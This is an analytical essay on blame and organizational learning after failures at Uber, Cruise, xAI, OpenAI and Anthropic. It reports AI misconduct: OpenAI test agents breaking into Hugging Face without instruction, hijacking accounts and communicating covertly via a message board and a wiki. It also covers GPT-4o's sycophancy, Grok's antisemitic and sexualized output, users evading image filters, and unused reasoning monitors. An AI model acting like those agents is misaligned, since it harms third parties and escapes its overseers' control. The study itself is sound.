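Experiments suggest that the public may also blame the machine less when a person has made a mistake. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about imaginary crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both made errors, participants blamed the machine less.

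Both failed in Tempe, so this result may help explain why Vasquez received so much of the blame. But the participants judged short invented stories in which they knew exactly who had done what. A real jury would hear days of evidence about the software, which could make its mistakes seem more serious or more excusable.

People seem to judge an automated car more harshly than an ordinary one when another driver caused the crash. In *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues found that participants held the maker of an automated car more liable than the maker or driver of an ordinary one, even though neither car was at fault. The automated car attracted more attention, so participants more readily imagined what it could have done differently. Cruise's leaders feared this kind of reaction in San Francisco, and their efforts to prevent it made things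 much worse for them.

### Cruise's crash and what it told regulators

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian who had entered a San Francisco crosswalk against a red light. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her. The Nissan's driver fled, and the police considered that driver most at fault. Cruise later said that its car could not have avoided hitting her but had mistaken the collision for a side impact. The car therefore pulled forward to get out of traffic and dragged her about 20 feet.

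The dragging was a technical failure, and Cruise separately failed to explain it to regulators. Most of what is known about the second failure comes from an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose report Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. The firm interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. Cruise paid for the work, and the firm did not interview the regulators.

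An engineer told colleagues about the dragging at 3:45 a.m. on October 3, and senior leaders were discussing it by 7 a.m. But they were preoccupied with early news stories that blamed Cruise's car for the whole accident and did not mention the Nissan. Cruise showed reporters a video that ended before the dragging, and kept telling them into the afternoon that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the pedestrian.

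Cruise planned to show regulators the full 45-second video and answer their questions. In three of that day's meetings, internet problems probably kept officials from seeing it clearly, and nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging. Before one meeting, a company lawyer had described the car's movement as the "biggest issue candidly". Some staff briefing officials did not know about the dragging until they watched the video with the officials, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

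Other evidence fits poor judgment better than a plan to conceal the dragging. The federal road safety agency received the full video within hours, and Cruise employees said they discussed the dragging openly with the city's police, fire and transport departments. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not show intent to mislead regulators. The firm blamed poor leadership, bad judgment, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators.

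That conclusion now looks too generous to the company. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash to influence a federal investigation, and it agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

Weak procedures also contributed. The full video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but nobody received a notification until 6:28. According to one employee, Cruise abandoned its written plan for serious incidents because it required too much manual work. Senior leaders also disbanded the main response group that evening, and a proposal for a smaller group to keep meeting was never carried out.

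On October 24, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit to operate driverless cars. The department said that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging and that the department had learned of it from another agency.

### Who left Cruise, and what left with them

Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, resigned in November 2023, and his co-founder Dan Kan soon followed. In December the company dismissed nine other senior people, including its chief operating officer, Gil West, and its heads of law and government affairs. Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise also laid off about a quarter of its workforce as GM scaled back its plans for self-driving cars.

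Vogt does not look like a scapegoat. He had insisted on approving what Cruise told the media. The day after the crash, engineers and safety staff asked whether to take the cars off the road until they had a fix. Vogt and West decided against it because of the cars' overall safety record, and Vogt called the crash an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare event. The cars kept driving with the same fault until regulators intervened three weeks later. Removing leaders who make such decisions can be part of repairing the organization, as it can after other kinds of executive misconduct.

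GM blamed poor leadership for Cruise's handling of the crisis and hoped that admitting this would help get the cars back on the road, according to *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* (Welch, 2024). Replacing executives would not fix the software that had misread a collision. Cruise separately hired an engineering firm, Exponent, to investigate the technical cause, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change how their software responded after a crash. The recall came before Vogt resigned, so his departure cannot have been a substitute for it.

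The layoffs interfered with the inquiry. Quinn Emanuel learned only afterward that one person who monitored the cars remotely had seen the pedestrian land on the hood, and that another had seen the car already pulling over. One declined an interview and the other did not reply. The firm also could not interview four contractors who had been at the scene, some of whom refused after losing their jobs. It did not think the missing interviews affected its conclusions, but a company investigating an incident should interview witnesses before laying them off.

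### Did either company learn?

The table answers the same four questions for both companies.

| Question | Uber | Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| Who took the blame? | The safety driver, whom Uber laid off and a court convicted | The chief executive and other senior leaders |
| What caused the failure? | A distracted driver, limited software, disabled braking and poor oversight | For the dragging, software that misread the collision; for the poor disclosure, leaders' decisions and weak procedures |
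| Did the company change the cause? | Largely, though its safety management system was unfinished in 2019 | It changed the software and replaced its leaders |
| Did the failure happen again? | No known repeat, but after limited testing | No known repeat, but Cruise never resumed driverless rides |

Both companies made real changes, but the absence of another serious crash is very weak evidence that the changes worked. In late 2019 Uber was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph, where a fatal crash would have been unlikely even with the old software. It expected to finish its safety management system, a company-wide method of finding and controlling risks, in 2024, but in December 2020 it agreed to sell its whole self-driving unit to Aurora, a rival developer.

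Cruise offers even less evidence. In December 2024 GM stopped funding its robotaxis, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. By then Cruise had resumed testing only with human drivers on board, so the software that pulled the car forward was never used in a driverless service after the recall.

A simple calculation shows how much driving a proper test would have needed. The San Francisco crash was the first in which a Cruise car injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles. If such injuries happen at random, and nothing had improved, the chance of driving m miles without another would be about:

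chance of no injury = e^(−m / 5,000,000)

After one million miles, the chance would be 82%, so a clean record would be almost no evidence that the cars had become safer. The chance would not fall to 5%, low enough to suggest an improvement, until about 15 million miles. The estimate of the original rate is also unreliable because it rests on a single injury, so the mileage needed could be much higher or lower.

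Testing whether Cruise had become more open would have been even harder. Its new managers could promise to tell regulators everything, but the promise would matter most after another serious crash, when the full story would again embarrass the company.

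## Chatbot failures in 2025: xAI names an employee, OpenAI and Anthropic describe a process

Cruise had to answer to regulators who could take its cars off the road, but when a chatbot misbehaves, the public often knows little beyond what the developer chooses to post. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, twice blamed a chatbot failure on an employee's unapproved change, though it never published a name. OpenAI and Anthropic instead described how their own testing had missed faults, much as software companies do in reviews after an outage.

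### Two unapproved edits at xAI

A system prompt is the standing instructions a developer gives its chatbot. In February 2025, users of xAI's chatbot, Grok, found that its prompt told it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet".

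xAI removed the instruction once users pointed it out, and Babuschkin said that "the system is working as it should". But the only safeguard that had worked was users reading the prompt, which they could do only after the change was live. One person had been able to change what Grok told the public, just as the engineer in the earlier example could remove a health chatbot's drug warnings. A newcomer's unfamiliarity with the company's culture might explain why this employee didn't ask, but not why xAI's software let the edit through.

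On May 14, someone changed Grok's prompt again, and the chatbot began bringing up unfounded claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said the change had broken its policies and that its existing review process for prompts "was circumvented", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025).

NDTV (2025) reports that xAI promised three reforms:

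- It would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.
- It would add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review.
- It would have staff watching around the clock for problems that its automated systems missed.

CNN asked whether xAI had suspended or dismissed the employee and got no answer. Grok's replies to users blamed a "rogue employee", but a chatbot's output is not evidence of what happened inside the company.

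The May failure had nearly the same cause as the February one. Both times, an employee changed the live prompt without approval. Either xAI introduced its review process after February and left a way around it, or it already had one, which the first employee also ignored. This fits part (b) of the substitution claim, that blaming a person makes a repair less likely, because xAI attributed the first failure to one person's conduct and the weakness remained three months later. But it doesn't show that blaming the employee delayed the repair, since a young company releasing products very quickly might have been just as slow to fix its review process if it had blamed nobody.

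### July 2025: antisemitic posts

On July 4, Musk announced that Grok had improved significantly. By July 8, it was calling itself "MechaHitler", praising Hitler and repeating antisemitic stereotypes about a user's surname. *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (Michigan Public, 2025) linked this behavior to a new instruction not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed the instruction on July 8.

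xAI did not blame an employee this time. It said that a code update at about 11 p.m. on July 7 had accidentally brought back some old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI then experimented with the instructions to find out which ones had done the damage. Willison (2025) quotes the three it identified. One described Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI concluded that they had led Grok to echo hateful posts in order to engage the user.

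Musk gave other explanations, first that Grok had been too compliant with users, then that there was "too much garbage" in the foundation model, the underlying model that the prompt is meant to steer (Maginative, 2025). All of these explanations could be partly true, but the one a company accepts determines whether it rewrites the prompt or trains a new foundation model. xAI deleted the old code, rebuilt the surrounding system and published the new prompt, while Musk promised a better foundation model.

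xAI never called the July update unauthorized, so the immediate cause differed from the one in May. A rule against unreviewed edits cannot stop a harmful change that the company itself releases. What the two failures had in common is that xAI did not discover how a change would affect Grok's behavior until the public was already using it.

The July failure also raises doubts about the reforms promised in May. xAI said it noticed the posts on the morning of July 8, but the faulty instructions stayed live until about 3 p.m. If a team was watching around the clock, it either missed the problem overnight or could not stop it quickly. Members of Congress asked xAI that month which of the promised checks it had introduced (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025).

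### Sexualized images

The next scandal began in late December 2025, when xAI added a button that let people on X, Musk's social network, edit images that other users had posted. Grok was soon producing sexualized pictures of real people, including children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok generated about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including more than 23,000 of children. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) cites this estimate but takes no position on the exact number.

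xAI and X blamed "adversarial users", who got around the safeguards with innocent-looking words such as "paint" and "floss". They also argued that users bear primary responsibility for what they generate. The users who asked for these images certainly deserve blame. But xAI had built the button, and since July 2025 its image model had been better at keeping a person's face recognizable after an edit. The commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, held the companies responsible because they developed, hosted and profited from the tool.

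xAI later restricted edits that put real people in revealing contexts and promised to look for abusive images without waiting for complaints, according to The American Bazaar (2026). There is some evidence that its changes helped. AI Forensics, another nonprofit, found people in minimal clothing in more than half of the Grok images it sampled around the end of December, but in only about 10% of those from mid-January. The samples may not be fully comparable, and the fashion for such requests may have been fading anyway.

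Dufresne found in June 2026 that the companies had not shown that their safeguards worked, and he considered the matter unresolved. He cannot fine the companies or force them to change anything. In October, New York City Council Speaker Julie Menin showed at a hearing that Grok could still make a sexualized image of her within seconds, according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*.

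This failure came from the design of a product, so neither the prompt reviews promised in May nor the code removal in July would have prevented it. Counting only repeats of the same fault would suggest that xAI had fixed its July problem, but counting releases that went out without adequate safeguards would suggest that it had not learned much.

### Devin Kim's lawsuit

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in a California state court in June 2026, alleging that xAI fired him for raising safety concerns. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Kim says he repeatedly complained that xAI was neglecting safety. He also says that Musk expected proper safety testing but that Kim's supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected it. Kim alleges that Ba fired him in September 2025, just before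 Kim was due to present to the company's leaders on safety.

The companies did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the lawsuit. At the New York hearing in October, Kim testified that only three of the company's 200 technical employees had worked on safety training. Gabriela Castillo Madrid, a government affairs manager for the company, testified that she was unaware of Kim's dismissal and allegations. Kang (2026), in *xAI Safety*, reports that Menin later told journalists she believed Castillo Madrid was lying under oath. Kang mentions no ruling or settlement in the lawsuit, so Kim's account remains an allegation.

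If Kim is right, xAI punished someone for a warning rather than for an error. Colleagues who saw this would have good reason to keep quiet about their own concerns, as part (c) of the substitution claim predicts. This would not show that his presentation could have prevented the image scandal three months later, because the concerns he has described publicly were mainly about discrimination, explosives and biological weapons. Kim has a financial interest in the case and now runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, though neither fact makes his account false.

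### How a blameless review works

A blameless review is a written analysis of an incident that explains why people's actions made sense to them, without assigning personal fault. Software engineers usually call it a blameless postmortem. John Allspaw, who ran technical operations at the online marketplace Etsy, described the method in *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture* (2012). Engineers whose actions had contributed to an outage gave a detailed account, without fear of punishment, of what they did and when, and what they saw, expected and assumed.

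Allspaw reasoned that nobody takes an action that seems senseless to them at the time. If an engineer deletes the wrong database, the reviewer needs to know why it looked like the right one, because it may look right to the next engineer too. An engineer who expects punishment will leave out those details. Allspaw denied that going unpunished freed people from accountability, since they still had to explain themselves and help make the system safer.

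Google made such reviews a standard part of site reliability engineering, its approach to running large online services. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book by Google engineers, recommends deciding in advance which events require a review, such as any loss of data, so that nobody has to accuse a colleague by asking for one. The review contains a timeline, the effect on users, the contributing causes and a list of repairs. Senior engineers check the draft, and each repair gets an owner and an entry in the work-tracking system.

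The health chatbot company's review might begin with a timeline that runs from Friday's edit to the first hospital admission. Under causes, it would list the missing approval step, the lack of any test for drug warnings, and the deadline. The list of repairs might look like this:

| Repair | Owner | Due | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block any edit that a second person has not approved | Head of engineering | June 14 | Try to publish an unapproved edit |
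| Test every edit with 200 questions about drug combinations | Head of medical safety | June 30 | Confirm that Friday's edit fails the test |

The last two columns matter because no one can ever say that the company has broken a promise to "improve testing". Most of the evidence that debriefs improve performance comes from teams that discuss their own work, so it supports written reviews like this one only indirectly.

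Some engineers doubt that people can avoid blame at all. In *Blameless postmortems don't work*, the consultant J. Paul Reed argues that blaming is a deep human habit, and that teams do better to notice when they blame than to pretend they have stopped.

A more serious criticism for AI developers is that blameless reviews can hide managers' decisions. A review may list "deadline pressure" as a cause without mentioning that someone set the deadline and perhaps refused to move it. The engineers who write the review often report to that person, and a rule against naming individuals gives them a polite reason to stop there. The method doesn't require this. A reviewer can write that the head of product kept the Friday deadline because a competitor was about to launch, then ask why that seemed reasonable, as she would about the engineer's edit. The company can only change how it makes such decisions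 if the review describes them.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day. It published a detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on May 2.

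Developers train such models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the model to produce answers that score higher. OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like answers that agree with them. OpenAI thought the new score had weakened the influence of its main one, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that other changes in the update may have contributed.

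The new version did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favorable results and launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

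This account goes further than many blameless reviews because it describes a decision to release the model despite a warning. It blames no employee, but it also leaves out who made the decision and whether competition or a deadline influenced it. OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as a reason to block a launch even when the metrics look good, to test for sycophancy, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. It did not publish an owner or a date for any of these changes, though it may have assigned them internally.

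Restoring the old version removed the faulty update, but the pressure that led to it remained. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained, and the company soon brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. In November, seven lawsuits in California alleged that GPT-4o was dangerously sycophantic and had contributed to suicides and delusions. If the allegations are right, the problem went beyond the April update. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

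### Anthropic's three bugs, and three more

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traced the complaints to three overlapping bugs in the systems that run the models:

- Some requests went to servers set up for much longer conversations. This affected under 1% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4, until a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic raised the share to 16% in the worst hour.
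- A faulty setting on some servers occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.
- A change to the code that picks each next word exposed a hidden fault in other software, which sometimes discarded the likeliest word. An earlier workaround had been masking the fault since December 2024.

The third bug is an example of a latent condition. An engineer removed the workaround because the problem it addressed seemed solved, and someone equally careful would probably have done the same. Dismissing that engineer would have left the hidden fault in place.

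Anthropic also explained why it took weeks to find the bugs. Its tests did not pick up the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where problems had occurred. Complaints rose sharply after the traffic change, but nobody immediately connected the two. Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, run continuously on the systems customers use, and better tools for investigating complaints.

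A similar failure occurred within seven months. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which Anthropic published in April 2026 about its programming tool, again found three overlapping causes. Anthropic had reduced how much the model reasoned by default so that users would wait less. A bug made the model keep losing its earlier reasoning in some sessions, and an instruction to be brief made its code worse. These faults were new, but users again noticed the decline before the company's tests confirmed it. Anthropic seems to have fixed the 2025 bugs without fully fixing its ability to detect new ones. It responded with stricter controls on changes to the system prompt, including wider testing and more gradual releases.

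### What the three companies' accounts have in common

The table compares xAI's account of the July posts, which blamed no employee, with the accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025.

| | xAI, July | OpenAI, May | Anthropic, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cause given | Old instructions that an update restored | A new training score and no test for sycophancy | Three bugs and insensitive tests |
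| Management decision described | None | Launching despite testers' doubts | Privacy rules that slowed the search |
| Public owner and date for each repair | No | No | No |
| Later failures | Sexualized images, from a different cause | Lawsuits over the same model | New faults that tests again missed |

The failures are too different to show that OpenAI and Anthropic learned more because they blamed nobody. If an xAI employee really did evade a review, an honest account has to mention it. Anthropic was dealing with a server bug, which involved no such employee, so it may have found it easy not to blame anyone. The accounts also don't show how OpenAI or Anthropic would have treated an employee who deliberately broke a rule.

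Each company also investigated itself and decided what to publish. Any of them could have disciplined someone privately or left out an embarrassing decision, and no outside investigator had the access that Wells Fargo's and Cruise's lawyers had. xAI's record also shows the risk of judging a company by the tone of its explanations. Its July account was the most technical it had given and blamed no employee, but xAI released the image-editing button less than six months later.

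## OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (Agents are AI systems that can work on a task for hours without supervision.) Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI took about a week to discover that its agents had done it.

OpenAI's published accounts of the incident blamed no employee. But five weeks after they came out, news broke that the company had dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the investigation.

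### Eight weeks of warnings

On August 26, OpenAI published a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and a longer technical report. The table draws on both.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was exchanging messages and reaching the internet, neither of which OpenAI allowed | Leaders were still unaware of the messaging in early July |
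| June 27 | A security alert, which responders traced to agents using an improvised message board during a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| July 5 | An outage, and signs that someone had taken control of an internal system | OpenAI opened a security incident, rebuilt the system and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 17 | Hugging Face's announcement, a day earlier, of a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
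| July 19 | An alert about unusual account activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests |
| July 20 and 21 | Evidence linking its agents to the break-in | OpenAI told Hugging Face, then the public |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs. Missing a sign and failing to act on one are different problems. In late May, the information seems not to have reached the people who could have used it. On June 27, it reached people who understood much of it and let the test continue. Eight days later, the leaders handling the outage still did not know about the message board that on-call staff had found. Argote's definition of learning requires that other members of the organization can reach the knowledge, so by that definition OpenAI had learned nothing from either observation.

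The June 27 decision may have been reasonable at the time. The test measured how well the models could hack, so signs of hacking could have looked like the test working as intended. The alert looks more alarming in hindsight than it would have in June, especially if staff had seen many similar alerts turn out to be harmless.

The conduct The New York Times reported on September 29 is harder to excuse. According to the article's opening, reproduced in Marcus (2026), *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, two employees emailed top executives months before the attack to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could launch on time. The employees said OpenAI added no precautions. 凤凰网科技's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), a Chinese summary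 of the article, adds that employees named OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its head of information security, Dane Stuckey, as the people who made many daily security decisions.

The employees' worry about monitoring matches a weakness that OpenAI later acknowledged, though they spoke anonymously and their worry was too general to count as a prediction of this attack. The company had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

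Two employees warned the executives directly, much as Robbie Miller did at Uber, but the executives kept to the schedule. Fear of speaking up was therefore not why this warning failed. More reporting would have helped only if someone had been willing to delay a launch because of it. This again complicates part (d) of the substitution claim, that organizations with fewer reports learn more slowly.

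### What OpenAI wrote about its own decisions

The technical report ends with a plan of about seven pages, roughly six of them about technology. OpenAI is isolating its tests more strictly from the internet and extending its monitors to more training and testing. It is also training agents to stop or ask for help when a task is broken or impossible. OpenAI paused some training to make these repairs, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

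The remaining page, on incident response, is the most relevant to the missed warnings. In it, OpenAI promises to define which kinds of model behavior staff must report to people with more authority, and which teams must then take part. It also promises to decide who can pause work, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart. Clear authority over restarts would matter in a case like July's, when testing resumed two days after OpenAI opened a security incident.

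Under a new rule, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On June 27, responders traced the alert to real activity, but the test continued because nobody decided that it had to stop. The new rule would have required them to pause the test if the alert had been rated severe enough. The rule's effect therefore depends on how OpenAI rates alerts, and it was still developing the rating scale in August.

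Much of OpenAI's page on incident response describes what the company will do, but the page gives no dates and doesn't name who is responsible. OpenAI wrote that its safety committees had reviewed the work, but an outsider could not check in December whether the company had kept a particular promise. The repair list for the health chatbot would allow such a check because it includes deadlines and tests.

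OpenAI also described its own responsibility differently in the two documents. In the technical report, it wrote that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the summary, it wrote that they should have, and listed weak escalation among the contributing causes. The summary's wording is more useful for learning because it admits that the company fell short of a standard.

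Neither document explains why people acted as they did. OpenAI left that to a continuing review of how it detects and responds to such incidents. Several questions were therefore still open:

- Why didn't the observation in late May reach the leaders who handled the July outage?
- What did the on-call staff know on June 27, and did they have the authority to stop the test?
- Who approved the restart on July 7?
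- Did the launch schedule influence any of these decisions?

Allspaw's blameless reviews are meant to answer these questions. OpenAI had a good reason not to wait for the answers, since other companies needed to know quickly what capable agents could do. It promised to keep sharing what it learned but did not specifically commit to publishing the review.

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it had given the agents, and that Hugging Face's own account contained more technical evidence. In September, CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) reported that outside researchers had found that OpenAI's agents hijacked Hugging Face accounts and looked for flaws in the site as early as May. OpenAI had already disclosed that agents used other people's Hugging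 Face credentials that month. It wrote that it had no evidence linking this to the July attack.

Fortune (2026) reported another case that month: OpenAI's agents had communicated for about two months through a little-visited German programming wiki. After the Hugging Face incident, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said the company refused to answer. A company can report carefully on one incident and still leave the public unaware of similar ones.

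### Six days for the outside investigators

OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to study the agents' behavior independently. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, did the work. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they had planned a single two-day visit to OpenAI, but when they raised questions about the data, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a fuller set. They spent six days there in total, over three visits between July 29 and August 16.

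The three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files, far too much for them to read. They handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. These included a model that had taken part in the attack, according to *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026). The investigators did not get access to the internal model behind 95% of the agents involved in the attack.

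The limits on scope mattered more for organizational learning. OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13, which left out the observation in late May. It also excluded its own investigation and planned repairs. The investigators could describe in detail how about 1,200 agents shared information and how about 700 of them joined the attack, but the question of why the on-call staff had let the test run was outside their scope.

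OpenAI also hired outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to help check its findings. The lawyers who investigated Wells Fargo and Cruise also worked for those companies, but they interviewed staff and read internal messages to find out who had decided what.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where METR noted otherwise. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its experiments.

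The investigators also disclosed that they knew their report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their judgments while drafting and editing. They stood by their conclusions. A company deciding whether to invite outside investigators faces much the same choice as a pilot deciding whether to report an error. Jackson and Ford object to the arrangement because the company that built the model chose the investigators and decided what they saw.

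### Three researchers lose their jobs

The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1 that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

OpenAI said that the three researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the Journal's report was about confidential information that they had allegedly shared with an outside AI safety organization. On October 9, OpenAI added that an investigation had found violations of clear policies. It called the violations a breach of trust and said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers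 in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, which it did not specify. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. Companies often have ordinary reasons to say little about a dismissal. The dispute may end up in court, and a detailed explanation could reveal information the company wants to protect.

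The researchers denied wrongdoing in a joint letter on October 8, and each gave a separate account:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter said that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes that OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.
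- Wang said OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and the IT department never acted on her request to remove it.

All three also denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, a news site. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that they called the company's reasons for firing them pretexts, which OpenAI denied.

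The two sides' accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Korbak could have had permission to talk to METR and still have shared something he should have withheld. Balesni and his managers could have disagreed about which details were sensitive. In Wang's case, it would help to know whether she used the access after she no longer needed it. Reviewers following a just culture approach would ask which rule each of them broke, whether they knew it applied, and whether colleagues who did the same kept their jobs. The public statements include none of this information, so there is no good basis for deciding that either side is right.

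The three were not, however, scapegoats for the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI did not accuse them of causing it or of missing the warnings, and it did not present their departure as a repair. Its technical changes were under way weeks before it dismissed them. The dismissals are therefore weak evidence about part (b), that removing a person makes a repair less likely. They are more relevant to part (c), that people who expect punishment report less, because two of the three had been helping to find out what went wrong.

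### Would their colleagues still speak up?

In their letter, the researchers wrote that the way OpenAI handled the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They addressed the letter to several of the company's oversight bodies, including the two committees that OpenAI named as reviewers of its repairs. Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next, "without being told why".

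The three dismissals could discourage reporting even if OpenAI had good grounds for all of them, because colleagues respond to the punishment they expect. While American pilots can look up the conditions under which the aviation regulator will waive a penalty, an OpenAI researcher whom METR asks to explain some data cannot look up what Korbak did wrong. The researcher's safest course is to share less than the rules allow, or to let someone else answer. OpenAI could reduce this effect by privately telling staff which rules the three broke and what staff may safely share.

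There is also a serious argument for dismissing the three employees. Outside investigations depend on companies sharing material they would normally keep secret, and OpenAI gave METR more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. A company that could not punish careless or deliberate leaks might share much less. If the three did break clear rules, dismissing them could make future cooperation easier to defend inside the company.

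The letter is weak evidence of how OpenAI's staff behaved afterwards. Its writers had an interest in the dispute, and they had already left, so they were describing other people's fears. An anonymous staff survey would be better evidence. So would a count of the safety concerns employees raised before and after October 1, though such counts are hard to interpret.

The researchers also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR. Instead, OpenAI named METR among its first embedded outside assessors in November. The appointment does not show whether employees talk to METR as freely as before.

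David Robinson's departure also became public that week. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches. He resigned after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic on October 3. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes that TechCrunch reported no connection with the three dismissals, so his resignation should not count as evidence that the dismissals frightened people.

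Robinson objected to the way OpenAI learns, which is to release products, look for problems and then improve its safeguards. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment. Robinson wrote that it "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures are growing as AI systems become more capable. He wants AI companies to take the kind of care that nuclear plants do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*).

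Learning from failure works well when each failure is small enough to recover from. Robinson argues that it is becoming less safe to assume failures will be that small. The Hugging Face attack only partly fits his argument, because the model mainly responsible was never meant for release. More caution about launches would have prevented the attack only if it had also made internal testing more careful. But if the Times' account is right, the launch schedule was the reason executives would not slow down the tests.

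### When the agent gets the blame

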